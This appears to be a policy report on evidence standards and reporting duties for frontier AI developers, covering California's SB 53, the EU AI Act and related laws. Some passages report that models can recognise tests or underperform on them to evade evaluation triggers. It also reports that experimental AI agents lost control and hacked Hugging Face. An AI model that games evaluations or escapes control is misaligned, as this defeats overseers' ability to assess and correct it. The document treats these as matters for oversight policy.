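Assuming that tests are independent can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose one dangerous system in ten recognises that it is being tested and passes everything. Of the 200 dangerous systems, 20 now pass all five tests for this reason, and about two of the rest pass by luck. Since 472 safe systems also pass, the chance that a system with five clean results is dangerous is about 22 in 494, or 4.4%, ten times the earlier figure. If all five tests have exactly the same blind spot, they provide only as much evidence as one test, and the chance is back to 10%. Before multiplying probabilities across tests, an official should ask whether the tests used different methods and different testers.

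Guessed reporting rates are just as risky. In the chatbot example, the upper bound is 6 in 10,000 if people report half of all incidents and 3 in 100 if they report one in a hundred, so someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the rate. It is more honest to give the bound for several rates and say which rate is best supported, even if the range is very wide.

The correction also depends on a guess about what the developer would have published. If a developer withholds all its biology results for security reasons, good and bad alike, the missing results are weaker evidence of danger than if it withheld only the bad ones.

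Finally, an official can become so suspicious that nothing would reassure them. They might dismiss a clean result as cherry-picked, take silence as a cover-up and treat a warning as advertising. Weatherall and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, which found that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can permanently polarise people.

Even a hand-picked clean result should reassure the official slightly. If the lack of a clean result would raise the official's estimate of the chance of danger, seeing one has to lower it. In the five-test example, the developer has a clean result to publish 98.4% of the time, and seeing it lowers the estimate from 20% to 18.7%. The other 1.6% of the time, the developer has none, and the estimate rises to almost 100%. Weighted by how often each happens, the two estimates average 20%.

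As a safeguard, officials can write down what in a developer's document would lower their estimate, and by how much, before they read it. They can also share this with the developer. A company with five clean results has a good reason to publish them all if that would lower an official's estimate to 0.4%, but not if the official would disregard them.

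## Deciding how much evidence to require before acting

An official who has allowed for missing results still has to decide whether the evidence justifies a rule. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the evidence dilemma, in which officials risk a bad rule if they act now and avoidable harm if they wait. The 2025 edition of their report warned that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that they could do harm, which is a stronger warning about acting too soon.

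The 2026 edition also attributes the dilemma to information asymmetry and a gap in scientific understanding. Governments can do much more about the asymmetry, because a law can reduce it by making developers report what they know. But researchers can't yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output or guarantee that it will avoid a particular harm, and a law can't make companies disclose what nobody knows.

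Governments may not be able to wait for certainty. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) warns that clear evidence may arrive too late for them to use.

### The case for a high standard

Nine months before the California report, some of the same academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that evidence of the risks behind "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard. They warned that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks. Their standard would clearly apply to a ban on releasing a model, but not to a registration form.

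One proposal sets four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Casper and colleagues call these unworkably vague and point out that a public database of AI risks arguably already meets the first. They also worry that someone could use such milestones to delay a decision forever. The blueprint is the most useful of the four because it would commit people to saying in advance what evidence would change their minds.

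Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make a different argument in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote. They say it makes no sense to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks), because there are no past cases to check the estimate against, and so policymakers should not act on such guesses. This is a good argument against banning a product because a survey of experts put the risk at 10%. But it doesn't show that the risk is small, and it barely applies to harms that are already happening.

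The California report by Bommasani and colleagues says that policymakers can use theory, simulations and history as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. Harm from AI is harder to predict, however. Physicists can predict the explosion because they have a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a new AI model will behave.

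The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. For example, if a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only the information a search engine would, its marginal risk is close to zero. The California report also recommends focusing on marginal risk. This is a sensible way to choose what to regulate, but it is harder to defend as a condition for any new rule. Measuring marginal risk often requires access to the model and the developer's records, so a government that waits for the measurement may depend on companies to provide that access.

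The standard also needs to reflect how much evidence already exists for each risk. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* listed bias among the risks with established evidence of harm, along with scams, fake intimate imagery and privacy violations. This contradicts Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre, whom Casper and colleagues quote as calling action on AI discrimination a solution to a problem that doesn't really exist. The dilemma is hardest for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems, for which the report found growing but incomplete evidence.

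### The veto of SB 1047

California faced this choice in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. It would also have required developers to be able to turn those models off. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

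In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the Governor of California agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he would not accept a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which seems to mean a study of where their capabilities are heading. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had gone further in a letter to him, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

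Newsom also objected to the bill's design. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also said that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, and that covering only large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. More evidence about catastrophes would not have answered these objections, because they concern which systems a law should cover.

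Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support, saying in a California State Senate press release that some of the world's leading AI minds had crafted it. That is a weak reply, since experts can draft a bill about a risk that nobody has demonstrated. The news site Transformer gave a better one, conceding that no AI system had yet helped amateurs design a biological weapon but pointing out that ideally nobody will ever see such evidence. A government that demands proof from a real catastrophe can act only after one has happened.

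Newsom wanted a forecast rather than that sort of proof. But forecasters need to know how capable the latest models are and how developers plan to control them, and the safety plans in SB 1047 would have supplied some of that information. He could have asked for a narrower bill that kept the plans and dropped the liability. Instead he turned to Fei-Fei Li and other experts, whose work became the California report.

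*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found in June 2025 that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto of SB 1047. For example, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. Five months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Officials should therefore check a 2024 statement about missing evidence before repeating it, although none of these events shows that SB 1047 would have prevented any harm.

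### Why thin evidence can be a reason to act

Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They reach the opposite conclusion about process regulation, in five steps:

1. Researchers and companies systematically overlook some AI risks, because those risks are hard to measure, have no precedent, or are awkward for whoever holds the data.
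2. A lack of evidence therefore partly reflects who looked and what they published.
3. Waiting won't correct this, because the companies that could produce the missing evidence have little reason to do so.
4. Duties to document, test and report would produce it, and they cost much less than bans.
5. Policymakers who want evidence-based policy should therefore adopt these duties first.

The first two steps are well supported. The third is too strong, because evidence about some risks grew while most reporting was still voluntary, as developers published system cards and outside researchers tested the models they could access. But waiting does little to reveal records that a developer prefers to keep private, so the argument is strongest for information that only the developer has.

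The fourth step works only if the duty would produce evidence that helps answer the question. A register of large models would show how many there are and who built them, but not whether one of them could help a novice make a weapon. Before supporting a duty, officials can write down the possible answers and what they would do after each. If they would do the same thing in every case, the duty isn't worth imposing, even if the burden is small.

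Casper and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend compute thresholds, which apply a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Critics object that size is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues agree that rules on what companies may release need more careful criteria, but they think a threshold is good enough for a duty to register, because a mistake would mainly mean that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They add that governments may have no better measure until they can assess the risks themselves.

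A threshold can also miss a dangerous model, which may do far more harm than unnecessary paperwork. Developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions instead of when they train it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make training thresholds less effective. The California report adds that a given level of performance now takes less computing power, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Newsom's worry about false security therefore applies to a register too, if officials take a model's absence from it as a sign of safety. The California report calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and says governments should be able to change the measure as well as the number. They could also count a model's users, for instance.

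### Objections to reporting duties

Companies may object that these duties cost too much. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things they propose, such as risk assessments and releasing models in stages. This is a fair answer to those three companies, but not to a developer that has promised nothing, and they don't estimate the cost for anyone. The reply also weakens their claim about benefits, because a duty that a company already meets will produce little new evidence. Most of the new evidence would come from work that companies don't do now, which will involve more than filling in a form.

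Legally requiring a practice can stop a company from dropping it when it becomes inconvenient. Transformer cites reports that OpenAI rushed its safety testing as a reason to hold companies to their promises. Governments can also keep compliance costs down by asking companies for the same documents. The California report recommends that states coordinate in this way, since describing one model in several formats raises a company's costs without providing more information.

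Another fear is that reporting will lead to stricter rules. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) considers this unlikely because lawmakers would still have to pass a separate substantive law. Casper and colleagues reply that if stricter rules did follow, the information itself would have persuaded people to act. Their answer is better but incomplete, because a reporting law also creates an office, a list of companies and a group of specialists, all of which make the next law easier to pass whatever the reports contain. California followed its reporting law, SB 53, with a law on independent auditors about a year later. To reassure companies, legislators could promise to review the duty on a fixed date and to drop any question whose answers nobody has used.

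A duty to document could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Casper and colleagues expect it to encourage them to look, as long as the public and the courts can examine the documents. They call this the "7D effect", short for a "duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds". They also propose letting courts compare developers' records, which would give each developer a reason to do its safety work well.

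Whether this works depends on how lawmakers word the reporting duty. If a developer has to report only the dangers it knows about, it can avoid reporting by not running the test. Requiring it to run certain tests and report all the results removes most of the temptation to do this, and Casper and colleagues want risk assessments to be mandatory. But a developer could still choose the weakest test the law allows, and comparing it with its competitors would expose this only if at least one of them had tested more thoroughly. The idea was also untried on AI in February 2025, when Casper and colleagues found that none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed let courts make such comparisons.

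The line between process and substance is less clear than it must be for the argument to work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarised the bill as requiring anyone who spends $100 million on a model to write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them. Writing and publishing the rules is process. But if a company's rules forbid releasing a model that fails a certain test, a law that makes the company follow them bans that model's release. The bill's requirement that developers be able to turn models off is also substantive, because it affects what they build. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, ask only that developers document whether they have a shutdown procedure.

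A measure is process regulation if a developer that files every document correctly may still release a model with alarming results. If the developer may not release the model, the measure can work as a ban, and policymakers should ask for the evidence a ban would need. The same applies if a developer must wait for an outside assessor's report and no assessor is available.

### Company ties among the 2024 authors

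Casper and colleagues also charge that five of the 17 authors who called for a high standard in 2024 had company ties that their article did not disclose. They name Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Joelle Pineau, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux. Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. The article listed only their universities and research institutes. In October 2024 its authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, which it did not name, and that the views were their own.

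A later version, which 20 scholars published in the journal *Science* in July 2025, is much more open about company ties, listing them for at least eight of the scholars, including Li, Liang and Stoica. Some of these ties were not in the complaint, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta. The *Science* version lists none for Pineau or Varoquaux, whose roles may have changed by then.

The complaint about the 2024 article was justified, because a legislator deciding how much proof to require would want to know that some of the people recommending a high standard could gain from it. But Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive they don't demonstrate. The ties also don't refute the article. It contains no private data, so readers can judge for themselves whether costly rules need strong evidence.

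### Where the two sides agree

By 2025 the two sides were recommending many of the same things. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about the *Science* article, Bommasani said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments are not "paralyzed" without it. He also acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to block regulation. He and Casper were both in the group that wrote the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

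The *Science* article recommends that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to officials and the public. It also recommends incentives for testing before release, monitoring of harm afterwards and a safe harbour for outside researchers. Bommasani and colleagues had called for more transparency in 2024 but, according to Casper and colleagues, gave regulators no specific role in registration or incident reporting. The 2025 version is therefore much closer to process regulation.

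The California report takes a similar position, which it calls "trust but verify". It says policymakers should use what companies know about their own systems, but have others check what the companies say. It supports public disclosure, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and reporting of harms, though it doesn't endorse any particular bill. More recently, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, said that policymakers could greatly help research by getting frontier developers to report more.

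The two sides still disagree on how to handle substantive rules while the evidence is incomplete. One proposal is to agree in advance that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then its developer must take certain precautions. The *Science* article supports such "if-then" plans because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on how to respond. Transformer proposes that the law require companies to write and follow these plans but not dictate their contents, because nobody yet knows enough to settle the details.

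If-then plans only postpone the argument about proof, since someone still has to decide whether a model has reached the trigger. If the developer runs the test, it has an interest in the result. Models can also recognise a test or underperform on it, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a dangerous model might never set off the trigger. A plan therefore needs an outside tester and a rule for handling unclear results.

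### Matching the proof to the measure

A workable rule is to demand more proof the more a measure would cost if the danger turned out not to exist, and the harder the measure would be to undo. For the cost, an official can work out a break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ harm it would prevent if the system is dangerous

The measure is worth taking if the system's chance of being dangerous is above this figure.

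Suppose a government is considering a six-month ban on releasing a model. In this invented example, the ban would cost $300 million in lost benefits and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. The ban breaks even if the probability of danger is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%. In the earlier example of a safety test, two flags in five tests gave a 44% chance of danger, which would justify the ban, while a single clean result chosen from five left an 18.7% chance, which would not.

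Now suppose that registering the same model costs $10,000 and would prevent a thousandth of the damage, or $1 million, because the authorities would know about the model sooner. The break-even probability is only 1%, so the official should require registration in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that nobody can estimate these amounts with any confidence for an unprecedented harm. But even if the benefit were a tenth as large, registration would still be worthwhile at 18.7%.

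The evidence needed for a ban can depend on whether the release is reversible. If a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model when problems appear, so a regulator can ask for stronger evidence before blocking the release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, it cannot recall them. A short delay is easier to undo than such a release, so weaker evidence can justify the delay. The ban should end automatically after six months unless the regulator can use new test results to justify renewing it. Registration is easy to repeal, so it can stay in force for longer, but the government should review its threshold regularly because developers will keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power.

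## Requiring developers to report regularly

A regular reporting duty requires developers to provide certain information on a schedule, or each time they release a model, without being asked. It is the most direct way to obtain records that only the developer has. It also makes a missing report easier to interpret, because if the law requires both a test and a report, failing to report is a breach. Legislators have to decide who must report, what, when and to whom, how much the public sees, and what happens to developers that don't comply.

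### The fifteen objectives and the 2025 scorecard

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives, which are a good set of options for governments. Four are government AI institutes, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The other 11 concern documents, and the table sorts them into four groups.

Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions on the full list of objectives in February 2025. The EU fully met nine and partly met five, and lacked only the power for courts to compare developers' documents. South Korea and China each fully met three. The UK, Canada and the United States each met one, by having a government AI institute. Brazil met none, though a bill its senate had passed would have fully met three and partly met three others.

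| Group | Enacted by February 2025 | Main changes by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying models: registration, basic facts, computing power used | Registration in the EU, South Korea and China; basic facts in the EU | New York requires developers to register; California requires basic facts about each new frontier model |
| Assessing risk: the developer's own assessments, outside assessments, plans to reduce risk | Own assessments in the EU and South Korea; plans in the EU | California requires large developers to publish plans and summarise assessments; New York will from January 2027 |
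| Running systems safely: monitoring, security, shutdown procedures | Monitoring and security in the EU | California's plans must cover security; state advisers have proposed a shutdown duty |
| Using the documents: access for the public and authorities, comparison in court | Access in part in the EU, South Korea and China; comparison nowhere | California gives the public plans that may contain redactions |

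The scorecard counted laws that had passed but not yet taken effect, which made some countries look further ahead than they were. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and South Korea's law in January 2026. For the United States, the scorecard counted only national law, but the states have since done most of the legislating.

### Five laws compared

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they file or publish | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
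|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data, and risk assessments for the largest models | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, and confidential summaries of risk from internal use | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
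| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Registration from November 2026 and similar documents from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, and operators of "high-impact" systems | Results of risk assessments and safety measures | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
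| China's generative AI measures | Public services that could sway opinion | Details of the algorithm and a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service |

The EU's AI Act sets out what developers must document, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

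China's filing requirement works like a licence, because a company may not launch a public chatbot until it has filed. Justifying it therefore takes the stronger evidence that a substantive rule requires. The security assessment mostly covers whether the chatbot's answers are politically and socially acceptable, so officials elsewhere would learn little from it about weapons or loss of control.

### Who has to report

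Most of these laws count the arithmetic operations that went into training a model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate this with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that officials need only these two numbers to check it.

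California also sets a revenue threshold to lighten the requirements for small companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, says the law is aimed at the companies building the world's most advanced models. A developer that meets the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million only has to publish a high-level report on its model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It still has to report serious incidents.

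However, a developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A developer that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells nothing would be exempt from California's main requirements, no matter how capable its models are. Anthropic's draft federal bill would close this gap by also counting what a developer spends on AI research.

Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous models. For example, a small model trained on DNA sequences might help someone design a virus, even if training it took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) reports that SB 53's drafters have acknowledged that the threshold is an imperfect starting point.

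Legislators can plan for this by making the threshold easy to change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, according to a summary by the Governor of California (2025), but the legislature still has to pass them. In the EU, the Commission can itself apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it. This discretion makes it harder for developers to predict whether the law will cover them, but it lets an agency respond to a new kind of model without waiting for a new statute.

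### What the reports contain

California's law mostly lets developers decide what to disclose. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines catastrophic risks as those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

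There is a good case for this flexibility. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise. A statute that named particular tests would also soon be out of date.

The drawback is that developers can comply with boilerplate. If a law asks how a company tests for biological risk, the company could write that it "conducts rigorous evaluations with leading experts", which tells an official almost nothing. Legislators can avoid this by fixing the items in the report and leaving the methods to the developer. For each listed danger, a useful report would give:

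- every test the developer ran in the period, published or not, and how many times it ran each one
- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the result that would have made the developer delay or restrict the model, set before the test
- who made the final decision

The first item matters most. In the earlier invented example, three clean results out of five tests left a 44% chance of danger, but three out of three tests would leave about 2%.

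California's SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. This makes their promises enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework for it, separate from its existing voluntary policy. Anthropic may have done this only to meet the law's requirements, but officials can check whether a company's binding document leaves out anything that its voluntary one promises.

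### When reports are due

SB 53 sets some reporting deadlines by event, such as a release, and others by the calendar. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online guide to the law, explains that large developers must publish changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

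Reports tied to a release arrive when people most need them, but a developer under pressure to launch may write them in a hurry. These reports also don't cover models that the company never releases. Quarterly reports cover those models and let officials track changes over time, though a problem that appears just after one report may go unreported for three months. A law can combine the two, as California's does, but letting developers choose their own schedules makes it harder to compare one developer with another. If one reports in March and another in August, a difference between their reports may only reflect what changed between those months.

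### Who receives the reports, and who can read them

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes a July 2025 draft of SB 53 that would have sent incident reports to California's attorney general. The final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, along with the summaries on internal use, and leaves penalties to the attorney general.

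A prosecutor can act on a false report immediately, but companies that write to a prosecutor will have lawyers check every line. An emergency office may get franker answers and is used to preparing for disasters, but it has little experience with AI. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises California for dispersing the work and not creating a dedicated regulator. New York chose to set up a specialist office inside its financial regulator. That takes more money and time, but staff who read every developer's reports for years should get better at spotting what they leave out.

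Publishing the reports lets more people read them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits the law with allowing the public and independent experts to criticise companies' practices. But companies will put less in a document that competitors and criminals can read. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

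That record will help if the state later investigates, but nobody in government routinely receives the full text. Developers that signed the EU's safety chapter, by contrast, give the AI Office their complete framework.

The summaries on internal use have the opposite problem. California's *SB 53* (2025) exempts them from the state's public-records law, so outside researchers can't check whether the Office of Emergency Services has understood them. The state could still publish a short log showing who filed, when, and whether the report mentioned a model that had crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. The log would reveal no trade secrets and would show whether a company had stopped filing.

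### What a breach costs

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. The EU can fine up to 3% of revenue, or $600 million for the larger company. South Korea's maximum of about $20,000 would hardly matter to either. A company may care more about the publicity than the fine, however.

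A small fine can make it cheaper to break the law than to obey it. If thorough testing costs $5 million and the maximum fine is $1 million, a company that cares only about money will skip the testing. Larger fines fix this, but they also make companies' lawyers more cautious about what goes into each report. Legislators can reduce this side effect by keeping the heaviest penalties for false statements and missing reports, and by not penalizing companies for honestly reporting bad results.

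### Models that only the company uses

Reports tied to a release don't cover the period when a developer uses a model internally. For example, OpenAI was still testing the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, so no public report on a newly released model could have warned officials in time.

SB 53 is unusual in covering internal use, but its wording leaves gaps. Developers have to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses less has less to report. If a model broke into another company's computers, the harm might fall well short of the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so developers might not have to report an assessment of that danger.

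Other laws cover less. The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies put on the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service. China's measures exempt companies that don't offer the service to the public.

Internal use matters more as developers use AI to build the next model. In November 2026, advisers to California's government recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A rising figure would be a useful early warning, but officials couldn't tell from it whether the work was dangerous. A better trigger for a full report might be the day staff first use a new model for ordinary work. Developers may object that this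 date is hard to define, but they already have to decide when to give staff access.

### The federal attempt in the United States

The United States briefly had a national reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was much lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, in order to cover small but dangerous biology models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

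The administration began to enforce this in early 2024. That January, Boak reported in the Associated Press story *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* that developers would have to share vital information, including safety test results, with the Commerce Department.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Every quarter, a company would say whether it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The department would then send it questions about the training, the model's security, who held the weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer.

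This design had two advantages over California's later law. It would have covered models before developers finished training them, including models they didn't plan to release, and officials could have changed their questions as the technology changed. But the public would have seen little, because the answers were confidential.

The rule's legal basis was weak. Critics objected that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that the president was stretching it to supervise software. More importantly, the duty depended on an executive order, which the next president could cancel. A statute would have been much harder to remove, though also harder to pass. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Casper and colleagues wrote the following month that the revocation might permanently stall the proposed rule, and the department never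 finalised it.

### California's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so developers have been reporting under it for less than a year. Many of the documents it requires already existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that all the best-known American developers had published safety policies by December 2025.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so it has a reason to look for faults, but anyone can check the ones it lists because the frameworks are public.

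In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation of a breach. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the extra safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI read the framework differently, and told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance". If a framework is vague enough to have two plausible readings, the company can choose the one that is cheaper to follow, and a court may struggle to call that a violation.

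Officials also have no routine way to check what companies tell them. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's dispute with OpenAI has largely matched that prediction. In November 2026 California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

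If the claim is right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the rest. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the law sets a high bar for reportable incidents. The lawsuit relies on California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list of incidents from investigators.

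Singer and colleagues are more positive about the law. They call it a "critical first step" and say its purpose is to generate evidence for later policy. They say California must get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In their view, the state still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort through incident reports.

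Their study also shows how few people specialise in this area. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the report that inspired SB 53 and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The study discloses these moves, and they don't make its advice wrong, but officials who want an independent opinion on the law may need to ask people who didn't help design it.

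On 18 November, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI systems to design their successors. Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, which the state legislature has yet to consider.

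These proposals suggest that officials no longer think it is enough for companies to write their own standards and report on themselves. But some of the proposals, such as a shutdown power and a cap on certain research, go well beyond reporting, and justifying them requires evidence of danger as well as evidence that the reports are weak. The announcement is also political, since Newsom is likely to run for president in 2028 and uses it to attack Trump. Legislators could adopt the disclosure recommendations, which are much less burdensome, without accepting the rest.

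### What developers object to

The objection about cost is weakest for large developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a report on each new model, but ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy this duty, and most large developers already write one. Anthropic supported the law partly because it made existing voluntary practices official, though complying may cost rivals more if they don't already do this work.

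Trade secrets are a more serious concern. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The case has since gone to appeal. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has joined a brief defending the law on the grounds that basic disclosures can help identify bias and copyright problems.

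A rival could learn something from a detailed list of datasets but much less from a general description, so both sides have a point. The concern about rivals applies less to SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets. A legislature that asks for more detail in confidence has to give the agency enough security and staff to handle it.

Developers also object to different rules in each state. Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53, saying they wanted uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the law had some thoughtful provisions, but that its biggest danger was setting a precedent for states to lead.

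The state laws have been fairly similar so far. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules, found broad agreement on the outlines but disputes over definitions and scope, and warned that such details have often held up legislation.

A federal law would solve the problem if it required at least as much reporting as the states do. Until Congress passes one, a developer's preference for federal rules is not a good reason for a state to collect nothing. States could use a shared form, and if New York required something that California doesn't, such as a developer's registration details, the developer could add a page.

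## Collecting reports of incidents

Regular reports mostly describe what a developer planned and tested, while incident reports cover what went wrong and should reach an authority in time for someone to act on them. To collect incident reports, a government has to define an incident, set a deadline, and choose who receives the reports. It also has to decide whether to require reporting or protect people who report voluntarily, and then publish what it learns. Several incidents in 2026 show how much these choices matter.

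### How long the 2026 cases took to surface

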